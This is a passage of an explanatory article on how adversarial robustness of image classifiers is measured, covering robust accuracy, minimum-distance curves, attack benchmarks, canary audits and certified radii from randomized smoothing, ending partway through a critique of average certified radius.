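# Measuring adversarial robustness beyond accuracy: distance, certification cost, similarity thresholds and privacy

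## What robust accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Papers on them usually report robustness as a single percentage called robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. That number is easy to compare across models, but it is hard to measure and narrow in scope. Researchers have therefore proposed also measuring how far an input has to change before the model fails, how large a guarantee can be proved and how much computation the proof takes, how similar an altered input must remain to the original, and how much a model reveals about its training data.

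An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by 0.007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The altered picture, reprinted in surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017), still looks like a panda, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon.

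Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the network's loss (a score that rises as the answer gets worse) with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. They argued that it works because networks behave almost linearly, so small effects add up. If an input has n values, the weights on those values have average size m, and every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the weighted sum shifts by εmn. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so steps of 0.031 add up to about 95 times the average weight size. Random steps of the same size would do less damage because their effects would mostly cancel out.

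### Threat models and perturbation budgets

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, split it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may only care about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence, because a defence should not depend on secrecy about how it works. Results from different threat models aren't comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, notes that the success rates of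 a backdoor planted in training and of a printed patch that degrades performance measure different risks.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by choosing a distance and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under that distance. The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

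The usual L-infinity and L2 budgets for 32-by-32 colour images each allow changes that the other does not. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight levels. An attacker may move a red value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128, and may change every other value in the image by up to eight levels at the same time. Changing all 3,072 values by eight levels gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But that L2 budget allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 127 levels, far more than the eight allowed under the L-infinity budget.

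The standard budgets are conventions. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The reasoning is that changes this small should never alter the correct label. But a budget does not carry over directly from one image size to another. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found that attacks needed less distortion to reach a fixed success rate as the images got larger.

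### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack within the perturbation budget. Attack success rate is normally the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and an attack breaks 300 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 60%, and the attack success rate is 300/900, or 33.3%. In general:

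robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Some papers also count the 100 images that the model misclassified before the attack. The attack success rate is then 40%, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly, so a success rate is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which convention it uses.

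### Why the true value lies between two bounds

The ideal measure is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with size.

An attack searches for an allowed change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. Finding one proves that the model isn't robust on that input, but when the search fails, a better one might still have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with any real attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound.

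A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no change within a region alters the model's prediction, or a statement to that effect that holds with a set probability, as in randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that hold a certificate at the given budget, is a lower bound, because an input without a certificate may be safe all the same. So, leaving aside the small chance of error in the probabilistic kind:

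certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench contains one case where the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. A small five-layer network trained to be easy to verify has a proved accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, which leaves the robustness of 40 images unresolved in a test set of 10,000. Training for easy verification greatly reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images, to 44.73%. Most models have no such close bounds, because certification methods often give very loose lower bounds on networks not trained for certification. RobustBench therefore reports upper bounds.

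### How researchers measure it

The basic tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It repeats the fast gradient sign step many times:

new x = Π[x + α · sign(∇ loss)]

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For L-infinity, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the images this attack produces, a method called adversarial training, and reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

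PGD can fail to find adversarial examples, making a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network produces very large scores, its probability for the right class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one such CIFAR-10 model by a constant, its classifications stayed the same, but PGD began to work and the measured robustness dropped. Hiding adversarial examples from an attack in this way is called gradient masking.

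Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the default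 benchmark.

Measured robust accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports PGD and AutoAttack results for ImageNet models at 4/255. One wide residual network falls from 48.4% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small vision transformer falls from 46.0% to 43.1%, which reverses their ranking. The gap between them under AutoAttack is only seven images out of 1,000 and could easily be noise, but the first model's six-point drop is less likely to be.

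RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimization loop for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across RobustBench's four main tables in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024.

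The model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranks first on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, a modification of that model, ranks second. The table below lists a few RobustBench entries at 8/255, with attack success rates calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack success rate |
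|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 21.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| Small verifiable network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% | 27.0% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

MeanSparse led under AutoAttack until an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy by two points. The same happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, where another MeanSparse model fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind the leader's 42.66%. A lead of a point or two under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

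The attack success rates in the last column can mislead in a different way. The small verifiable network looks much better than the model by Mądry and colleagues on this measure because it has few correct answers for an attacker to change, but it classifies fewer images correctly with or without an attack.

The right ceiling for robust accuracy is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the models get. In a small study, they estimated that people also level off near there, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. A perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a picture shows, which the convention assumes doesn't happen.

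### What one number at one budget omits

Consider two invented models that tie on the usual report.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 60% |
| Median smallest change that causes an error | 14/255 | 9/255 |
| Certified accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 5% |
| Computing time per certificate attempt | 2 seconds | 1 hour |
| Accuracy under the worst rotation of up to 10 degrees | 30% | 70% |
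| Correct guesses about who was in the training data (chance is 50%) | 65% | 52% |

Model B's safe images are only narrowly safe. Half of its test images already fail at a budget of 9/255, whereas model A does not reach that point until 14/255. A robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, would show this difference, but accuracy at a single budget can't.

The certificates give reason to doubt the tie. Model A's true robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%, while Model B's is between 5% and 60%. A better attack in the future could therefore lower Model B's score to as little as 5%, and narrowing that range takes an hour of computing per image.

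Model B does better under rotation. Turning a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than eight levels, so it falls outside the L-infinity budget even though a person sees the same object. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm ball (the set of inputs within distance ε) does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend it as a well-defined first test, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail elsewhere. It is less clear how much testing beyond the norm ball matters. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading models face several kinds of change. That figure comes from one independent researcher's own software, so it deserves some caution. But the paper also summarises an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, with 16 models and nine attacks at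 20 strengths each, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

The last row concerns membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Robust accuracy does not indicate how vulnerable a model is to this attack, or whether it has protections such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Croce and colleagues compared models from their collection and found that only some of the robust ones leaked more about their training data than standard models.

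Averaging the rows into a single score would make the ranking depend on the weights. Bunzel refuses to combine even two measures, clean accuracy lost and robust accuracy gained, on the grounds that merging measures always hides information. The usual alternative is the Pareto front, the set of options for which no measure can improve without another getting worse. If models A and B are the only options, both are on the front, but a copy of model A that took longer to certify would not be.

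## How far an input must be changed: minimum distance and robustness curves

Robust accuracy fixes the size of the change and counts how many inputs survive it. The alternative is to take each input and find out how large a change it takes to break it. The minimum adversarial distance of an input x is the size of the smallest change that works:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ

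Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a chosen norm, such as L-infinity or L2, and x + δ must still be a valid image. An input the model already gets wrong has a minimum distance of zero.

Once these distances are known, robust accuracy at every budget follows by counting. An input survives a budget ε exactly when its minimum distance is larger than ε, so the robustness curve is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs)

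The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero, and it can only fall from there.

Take two invented models, C and D, and five test images. The minimum L-infinity distances, in units of 1/255, are:

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 (misclassified) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 22 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

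| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model D | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model C leads model D by 20 points at the standard budget of 8/255 but trails it by 40 at 10/255. Model D also leads at very small budgets because it classifies image 1 correctly.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 defences with 15 attacks and found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when the perturbation budget changed. Some of the attacks search directly for the smallest harmful change, so a single run gives the whole curve. Others, like PGD, work at a fixed budget, so the paper used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which they succeed. For example, if an attack succeeds at 8/255, the next run uses 4/255, and if that fails, the one after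 uses 6/255.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or model queries. A defence whose accuracy drops to zero after 100 steps takes more work to break than one whose accuracy drops to zero after 10, but the true robust accuracy of both is zero. This second curve therefore measures the attacker's effort.

A robustness curve can also drop sharply beyond the budget used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At a test budget of 0.1, the two versions have similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, the version trained with the smaller budget falls to 8.4%, while the other falls only to 68.2%.

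### Reducing a curve to one number

Robustness curves are hard to rank, so people summarise them. One summary is the median minimum distance, the budget by which half the inputs have failed. It is 10/255 for model C and 14/255 for model D. The median is insensitive to extremes, so model D's would still be 14/255 if its two weakest images failed at 1/255.

The mean distance is 8/255 for model C and 12/255 for model D, counting the misclassified image as zero. The mean equals the area under the whole curve, because each of the five images adds a strip one fifth high that runs from zero to its minimum distance. The average certified radius is the same kind of average, taken over distances proved safe.

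The area under the curve still depends partly on the choice of budget, because the curve has to stop somewhere. If the curves stop at 8/255, models C and D tie at 6.4/255. If they stop at 10/255, C leads by 7.8 to 7.6, and over the full curves D leads by 12 to 8. Running every curve down to zero removes that choice, but it counts changes so large that the picture may no longer show the same thing.

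The area also depends on clean accuracy:

area = clean accuracy × mean distance of the correctly classified inputs

For model C, the area is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a mean distance of 10/255 on its correct inputs has the same area as one with 60% and 15/255, although they would behave very differently in use. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, conclude that areas are not fairly comparable between models with different clean accuracies. Dividing the area by clean accuracy can instead favour a less accurate model. If model D had misclassified its two most fragile images from the start, its mean over correct inputs would rise from 12/255 to 17.3/255. It seems safer to report clean accuracy next to the area than to try to remove its effect.

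Another summary, adversarial hypervolume, takes account of how confident the model remains as the attack gets stronger. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, start from the margin, which is the probability the model gives to the right class minus the highest probability it gives to any wrong class. Let F(z) be the lowest margin an attack can reach with a change of size z, with negative values set to zero. The hypervolume for one image is approximately the area under F:

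AH = ∫₀^ε F(z) dz

In practice, they run the attack at ten evenly spaced budgets, average the ten margins, and then average over the test set. Under a smoothness assumption, the error from using N budgets instead of a continuous curve is at most a constant times ε²/N.

Suppose two models both fail on an image at 8/255. At perturbations of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, the first has margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the second has margins of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their minimum distances are identical, but their hypervolumes are 0.425 and 0.15, because hypervolume also reflects how close each model came to failing at smaller perturbations.

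A model can be confident without being robust. When Guo and colleagues removed synthetic images from the training data of one CIFAR-10 model, its robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8% while its hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reading the two measures together. Similarly, in their main results, a model with 61.8% robust accuracy has a hypervolume of 0.50, while one with 72.4% has only 0.43.

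Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant before they become probabilities inflates the hypervolume, because it pushes each positive margin towards 1. It leaves every classification, every minimum distance and the plain area unchanged.

### Checking the attack behind the curve

Like robust accuracy measured by attacks at a single budget, a robustness curve measured by attacks is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. An image that one attack breaks at 10/255 might be broken by a better attack at 7/255.

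AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues describe, turns the problem around and grades the attacks. It runs many attacks on the same model and keeps the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. These distances give the best known curve. An attack's optimality is then

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

where A is the area under the curve from this attack, A* is the area under the best known curve, and R is the area of a rectangle as high as the model's clean accuracy and as wide as the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. For model D, R is 22 and A* is 12. An attack that found distances of 4, 6, 15, 17 and 22 would have an area of 12.8 and an optimality of 9.2/10, or 92%. Clean accuracy multiplies every term and cancels out, so attacks can be averaged over different models. A score of 100% means only that the attack matched the best in the pool.

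Attacks in published comparisons often have unequal computing budgets. Some restart several times internally or search for good settings, so they query the model far more often than others. AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass through the network and gives all attacks the same limit. It also keeps the best altered image from the whole run, whereas many code libraries return the image from the last step.

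Cinà and colleagues report results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Only a handful did consistently well, including APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. More worryingly, the same attack could perform very differently depending on the library. On CIFAR-10, APGD reached an optimality of 90.9% in AdvLib but 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Other attacks crashed under particular conditions. A researcher who picked the wrong library could report a much higher robustness curve for the same model and nominally the same attack.

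*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the combination of attacks that comes closest to the best known curve for a given number of queries. The pool holds seven attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, plus variants with random restarts or particular target classes. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises average optimality the most per query. The combinations were chosen on 17 robust models and tested on 13 others. The table shows how often the largest combination, with 12,000 queries, did at least as well as AutoAttack on these 13 models. The L1 distance is the sum of all the changes.

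| Distance | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gain is clearest for L2. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. For L-infinity at the standard budget, AutoAttack is stronger by about 0.2 points on average. The whole-curve column deserves some caution. AutoAttack returns no minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and join the results with straight lines, whereas they tuned their own combinations for this measure. Unlike AutoAttack, their pool also has no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

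They also varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. To avoid this dependence on the budget, they propose a Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a model's curve by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the largest minimum distance that any model in the comparison achieved. Because the divisor is the same for every model, the index ranks models exactly as their mean distances would and, like mean distance, depends on clean accuracy.

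The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. One CIFAR-10 model comes third at 8/255, with 66.7% against 67.9% and 67.8% for the two leaders, but first on the index, with 87.7% against 83.8% and 83.7%. Whether it deserves first place depends on how much robustness beyond 8/255 is worth, given that even a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what a picture shows. The same model ranks in the bottom half under L1, L2 and L0 (the number of values changed), so the index still depends on the choice of distance even though it requires no budget.

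Durgule examined whether the path of an attack, as well as its end point, can show how robust a model is. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps, how similar the gradient's direction was from one step to the next, and the step at which the model first failed. The two adversarially trained versions ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure is a better guide to robustness than loss curves, which are a poor one.

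The loss comparison is weaker than it looks because the recorded paths come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two versions have nearly the same robust accuracy, so similar losses are expected. The gradient result is more informative. Early gradient agreement, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.76 for the version trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust version trained at 0.2. Steady gradients are evidently not necessary for robustness, at least in this one small network on one dataset.

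### Scores that need no attack

Strong attacks take a lot of computing time, so some researchers have tried to measure robustness without them. The scores ROBY (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and RDI (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) are calculated from unaltered images alone. Both use feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image. The idea is that a model should be harder to fool if the vectors for each class form a tight cluster, far from the other clusters.

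For RDI, the first step is to group the test images by the class that the model predicts and find the centre of each group. IntraD is the average distance from an image to the centre of its own group. InterD is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. Then

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust model. With an InterD of 10 and an IntraD of 6, RDI is 0.4. ROBY uses similar quantities but compares every pair of classes, and a lower score is better.

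ROBY and RDI are both fast. Chen and colleagues report that ROBY takes 1% as much computation as an attack. Song and colleagues report that RDI takes an average of 4.4 seconds per model, compared with 133 seconds for PGD. ROBY slows down as the number of classes grows because it compares every pair of classes, and 200 classes make 19,900 pairs. On a dataset with 200 classes, ROBY took 220 seconds and RDI took 9.

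The evidence that the scores track robustness is less convincing. Chen and colleagues compared ROBY with PGD's success rate on ten networks for each of three datasets and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But calculating the correlation between ROBY and average attack success from Song and colleagues' results for six other CIFAR-10 networks gives −0.04, which is practically zero. They argue that the scores of different models are hard to compare because ROBY rescales its distances separately within each model.

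RDI did much better in their tests. On five image datasets, with six or seven networks each, it ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. But the networks had no adversarial training, and the attacks were not strong. On CIFAR-10 the nominal budget was 0.1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.025. The networks kept between 9% and 25% accuracy on average, whereas AutoAttack reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero at 8/255. Song and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised RDI in almost every case, but that doesn't show whether RDI can rank adversarially trained models against each other, as required for a leaderboard.

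Even a high correlation is weaker evidence than the bounds that attacks and certificates give. Those bounds hold for the particular model under test, whereas a correlation found across earlier models may not hold for the next one. RDI measures distances between feature vectors, but an attacker changes pixels, and a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. Song and colleagues suggest building RDI into training to make models robust with little computation. That could weaken the correlation, because training could then improve the score without improving robustness. For now, these scores look most useful for quickly screening similar models before a proper attack.

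### Auditing with planted training examples

All of these summaries average over inputs, so a model can have a large mean distance and still fail on some inputs after a tiny change. The lower end of a robustness curve shows the test images that fail after the smallest changes, but the test set may not contain the worst cases.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, create difficult cases on purpose. They borrow the method from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check what the model reveals about them. Their version works as follows:

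1. Train a reference model on the normal data. For each training image, take the wrong class with the highest score as a replacement label.
2. Calculate the margin m, the score of the true class minus that of the replacement class, and estimate how low an attack could push it: m − ε × (the sum of the absolute gradients of m over all pixel values).
3. Pick the images with the lowest estimates, usually 1% of the training set, and swap their labels without changing the pictures.
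4. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
5. Attack each of these with PGD to bring back the original label, and record how often this works and how small a change is enough.

The experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1% canaries and a budget of 8/255, compared standard adversarial training with two variants. TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MART gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies.

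| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success on normal images | Canaries that learned the wrong label | Original label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three defences perform almost the same on the usual measures but quite differently on the canaries. A small change is often enough to restore a canary's original label; under standard adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries recover within 4/255. Jung and Szyller can also make the test more sensitive by moving each canary closer to the model's decision boundary and training again. Two rounds raised the recovery rate for TRADES from 64.3% to 73.8% and reduced the average change required from 5.28/255 to 4.27/255, although the model then learned fewer of the wrong labels.

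It is less clear what a high recovery rate implies about ordinary images. A canary is a mislabelled picture, probably surrounded by correctly labelled pictures of the same kind, so the model has to learn a small exception for it. Pushing the canary back to its true class corrects a mistake instead of causing one, as a real attack would. Some of the gap between canary recovery and attack success on normal images comes from the mislabelling itself. When Jung and Szyller picked both the images and the wrong labels at random, the recovery rate for TRADES was still 52%, compared with 39% attack success on normal images. The audit also needs a new training run, so it tests the defence as a method, not the exact model to be deployed. I would therefore read the canary results as a stress test of a training method, not as an estimate of how often its worst real inputs fail.

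The same audit works on certified defences. For randomized smoothing, the average certified L2 radius was 0.449 on normal images and 0.061 on canaries. For CROWN-IBP, which trains a network so that bounds on its outputs are easy to compute, the average L-infinity radii were 0.046 and 0.009. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, meaning no guarantee. Jung and Szyller never recovered a label inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held.

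## The certified radius and the dispute over its average

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance at which a method can certify the prediction, so it is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance. For large networks the usual method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

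### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

Randomized smoothing certifies a network's majority vote over many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, not its prediction for the original image. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so a small malicious change has little effect on the vote.

The noise has a standard deviation of σ on every colour value. The quantity that matters is p_A, the share of all possible noisy copies that the network assigns to the most common class. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

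1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify N fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. N is the certification budget, usually 100,000 in their experiments. Reusing the first batch would overstate the candidate's share, because the candidate won that batch.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, a value that the true share reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
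4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.977.

If σ is 0.5 and the candidate gets 90 of 100 votes, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.775. Φ⁻¹(0.775) is 0.756, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.756, or 0.378. Unless the bound is wrong, which has a 0.1% risk, no change with an L2 length below 0.378 can alter the majority vote. With 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound would rise to 0.897 and the radius to 0.63.

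The formula comes from a worst case. Changing an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. Of all the networks that give the candidate a share of p_A before the shift, the most fragile has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, a shift of length ‖δ‖ lowers the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a shift of 0.378 lowers the share from 77.5% to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

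The proof holds for any network, but one that classifies noisy inputs unreliably will get small radii or none. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows certified accuracy falling sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the network is trained only on clean images. The basic remedy is Gaussian training, which adds the same kind of noise to the training images.

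Real networks are usually more robust than the worst case. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to smoothness that the formula leaves out. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For one network trained with noise of 0.5, they estimated a constant of 19 near the test images, while a standard upper bound was almost 10 billion. The estimate helps explain the gap, but it can't support a certificate because it isn't a proven upper bound.

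The formula also treats all the other classes as a single opponent with a share of 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues give a second version that uses the runner-up's share, p_B:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

When the top two classes have shares of 45% and 10%, the simple formula certifies nothing, while this one gives a radius of 0.58σ. But this formula needs confidence bounds that hold for several classes at once. Delattre and colleagues show that splitting α between only the top two classes is a mistake, and they find it in earlier papers. The safe correction divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Their own method groups the unlikely classes together and usually divides α by only three to five. Two papers can therefore report different radii for the same network because they computed the confidence bounds differently.

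### From single radii to a curve and an average

Plotting certified accuracy against the radius r gives a certified version of the robustness curve.

This curve depends on σ. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For a radius of 3.0, the best σ was 1.0, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% accuracy on unaltered images.

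Every curve also drops abruptly to zero. Even if all N copies agree, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), which is about 3.8σ for the usual settings. With σ at 0.25, certified accuracy is therefore zero at a radius of 1.0 for any model. This zero comes from a limit of the test and isn't evidence that an attack of that size would succeed.

The average certified radius (ACR) reduces the curve to one number, the area under it. Like the mean minimum distance, it counts wrongly classified inputs as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, adopted it because two curves are hard to compare unless one is higher everywhere. They had exactly this problem with their own training method, MACER, and an earlier one based on adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.25, their results were:

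| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 |

MACER is ahead at small radii and behind at 0.75. ACR gives it the win.

Other researchers quickly adopted the measure. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised a model and claimed a new record. Of those ten, eight reported ACR, and seven claimed the record on ACR alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

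### The case against ACR

Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon ACR. Part of their case is a classifier that ignores the picture and always answers "cat". On pictures of cats, all the noisy copies agree, so the certified radius is at the ceiling, and the ceiling rises without limit as N grows. With K equally common classes, the ACR is one Kth of the ceiling. It exceeds any target M once

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ)

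(The printed proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

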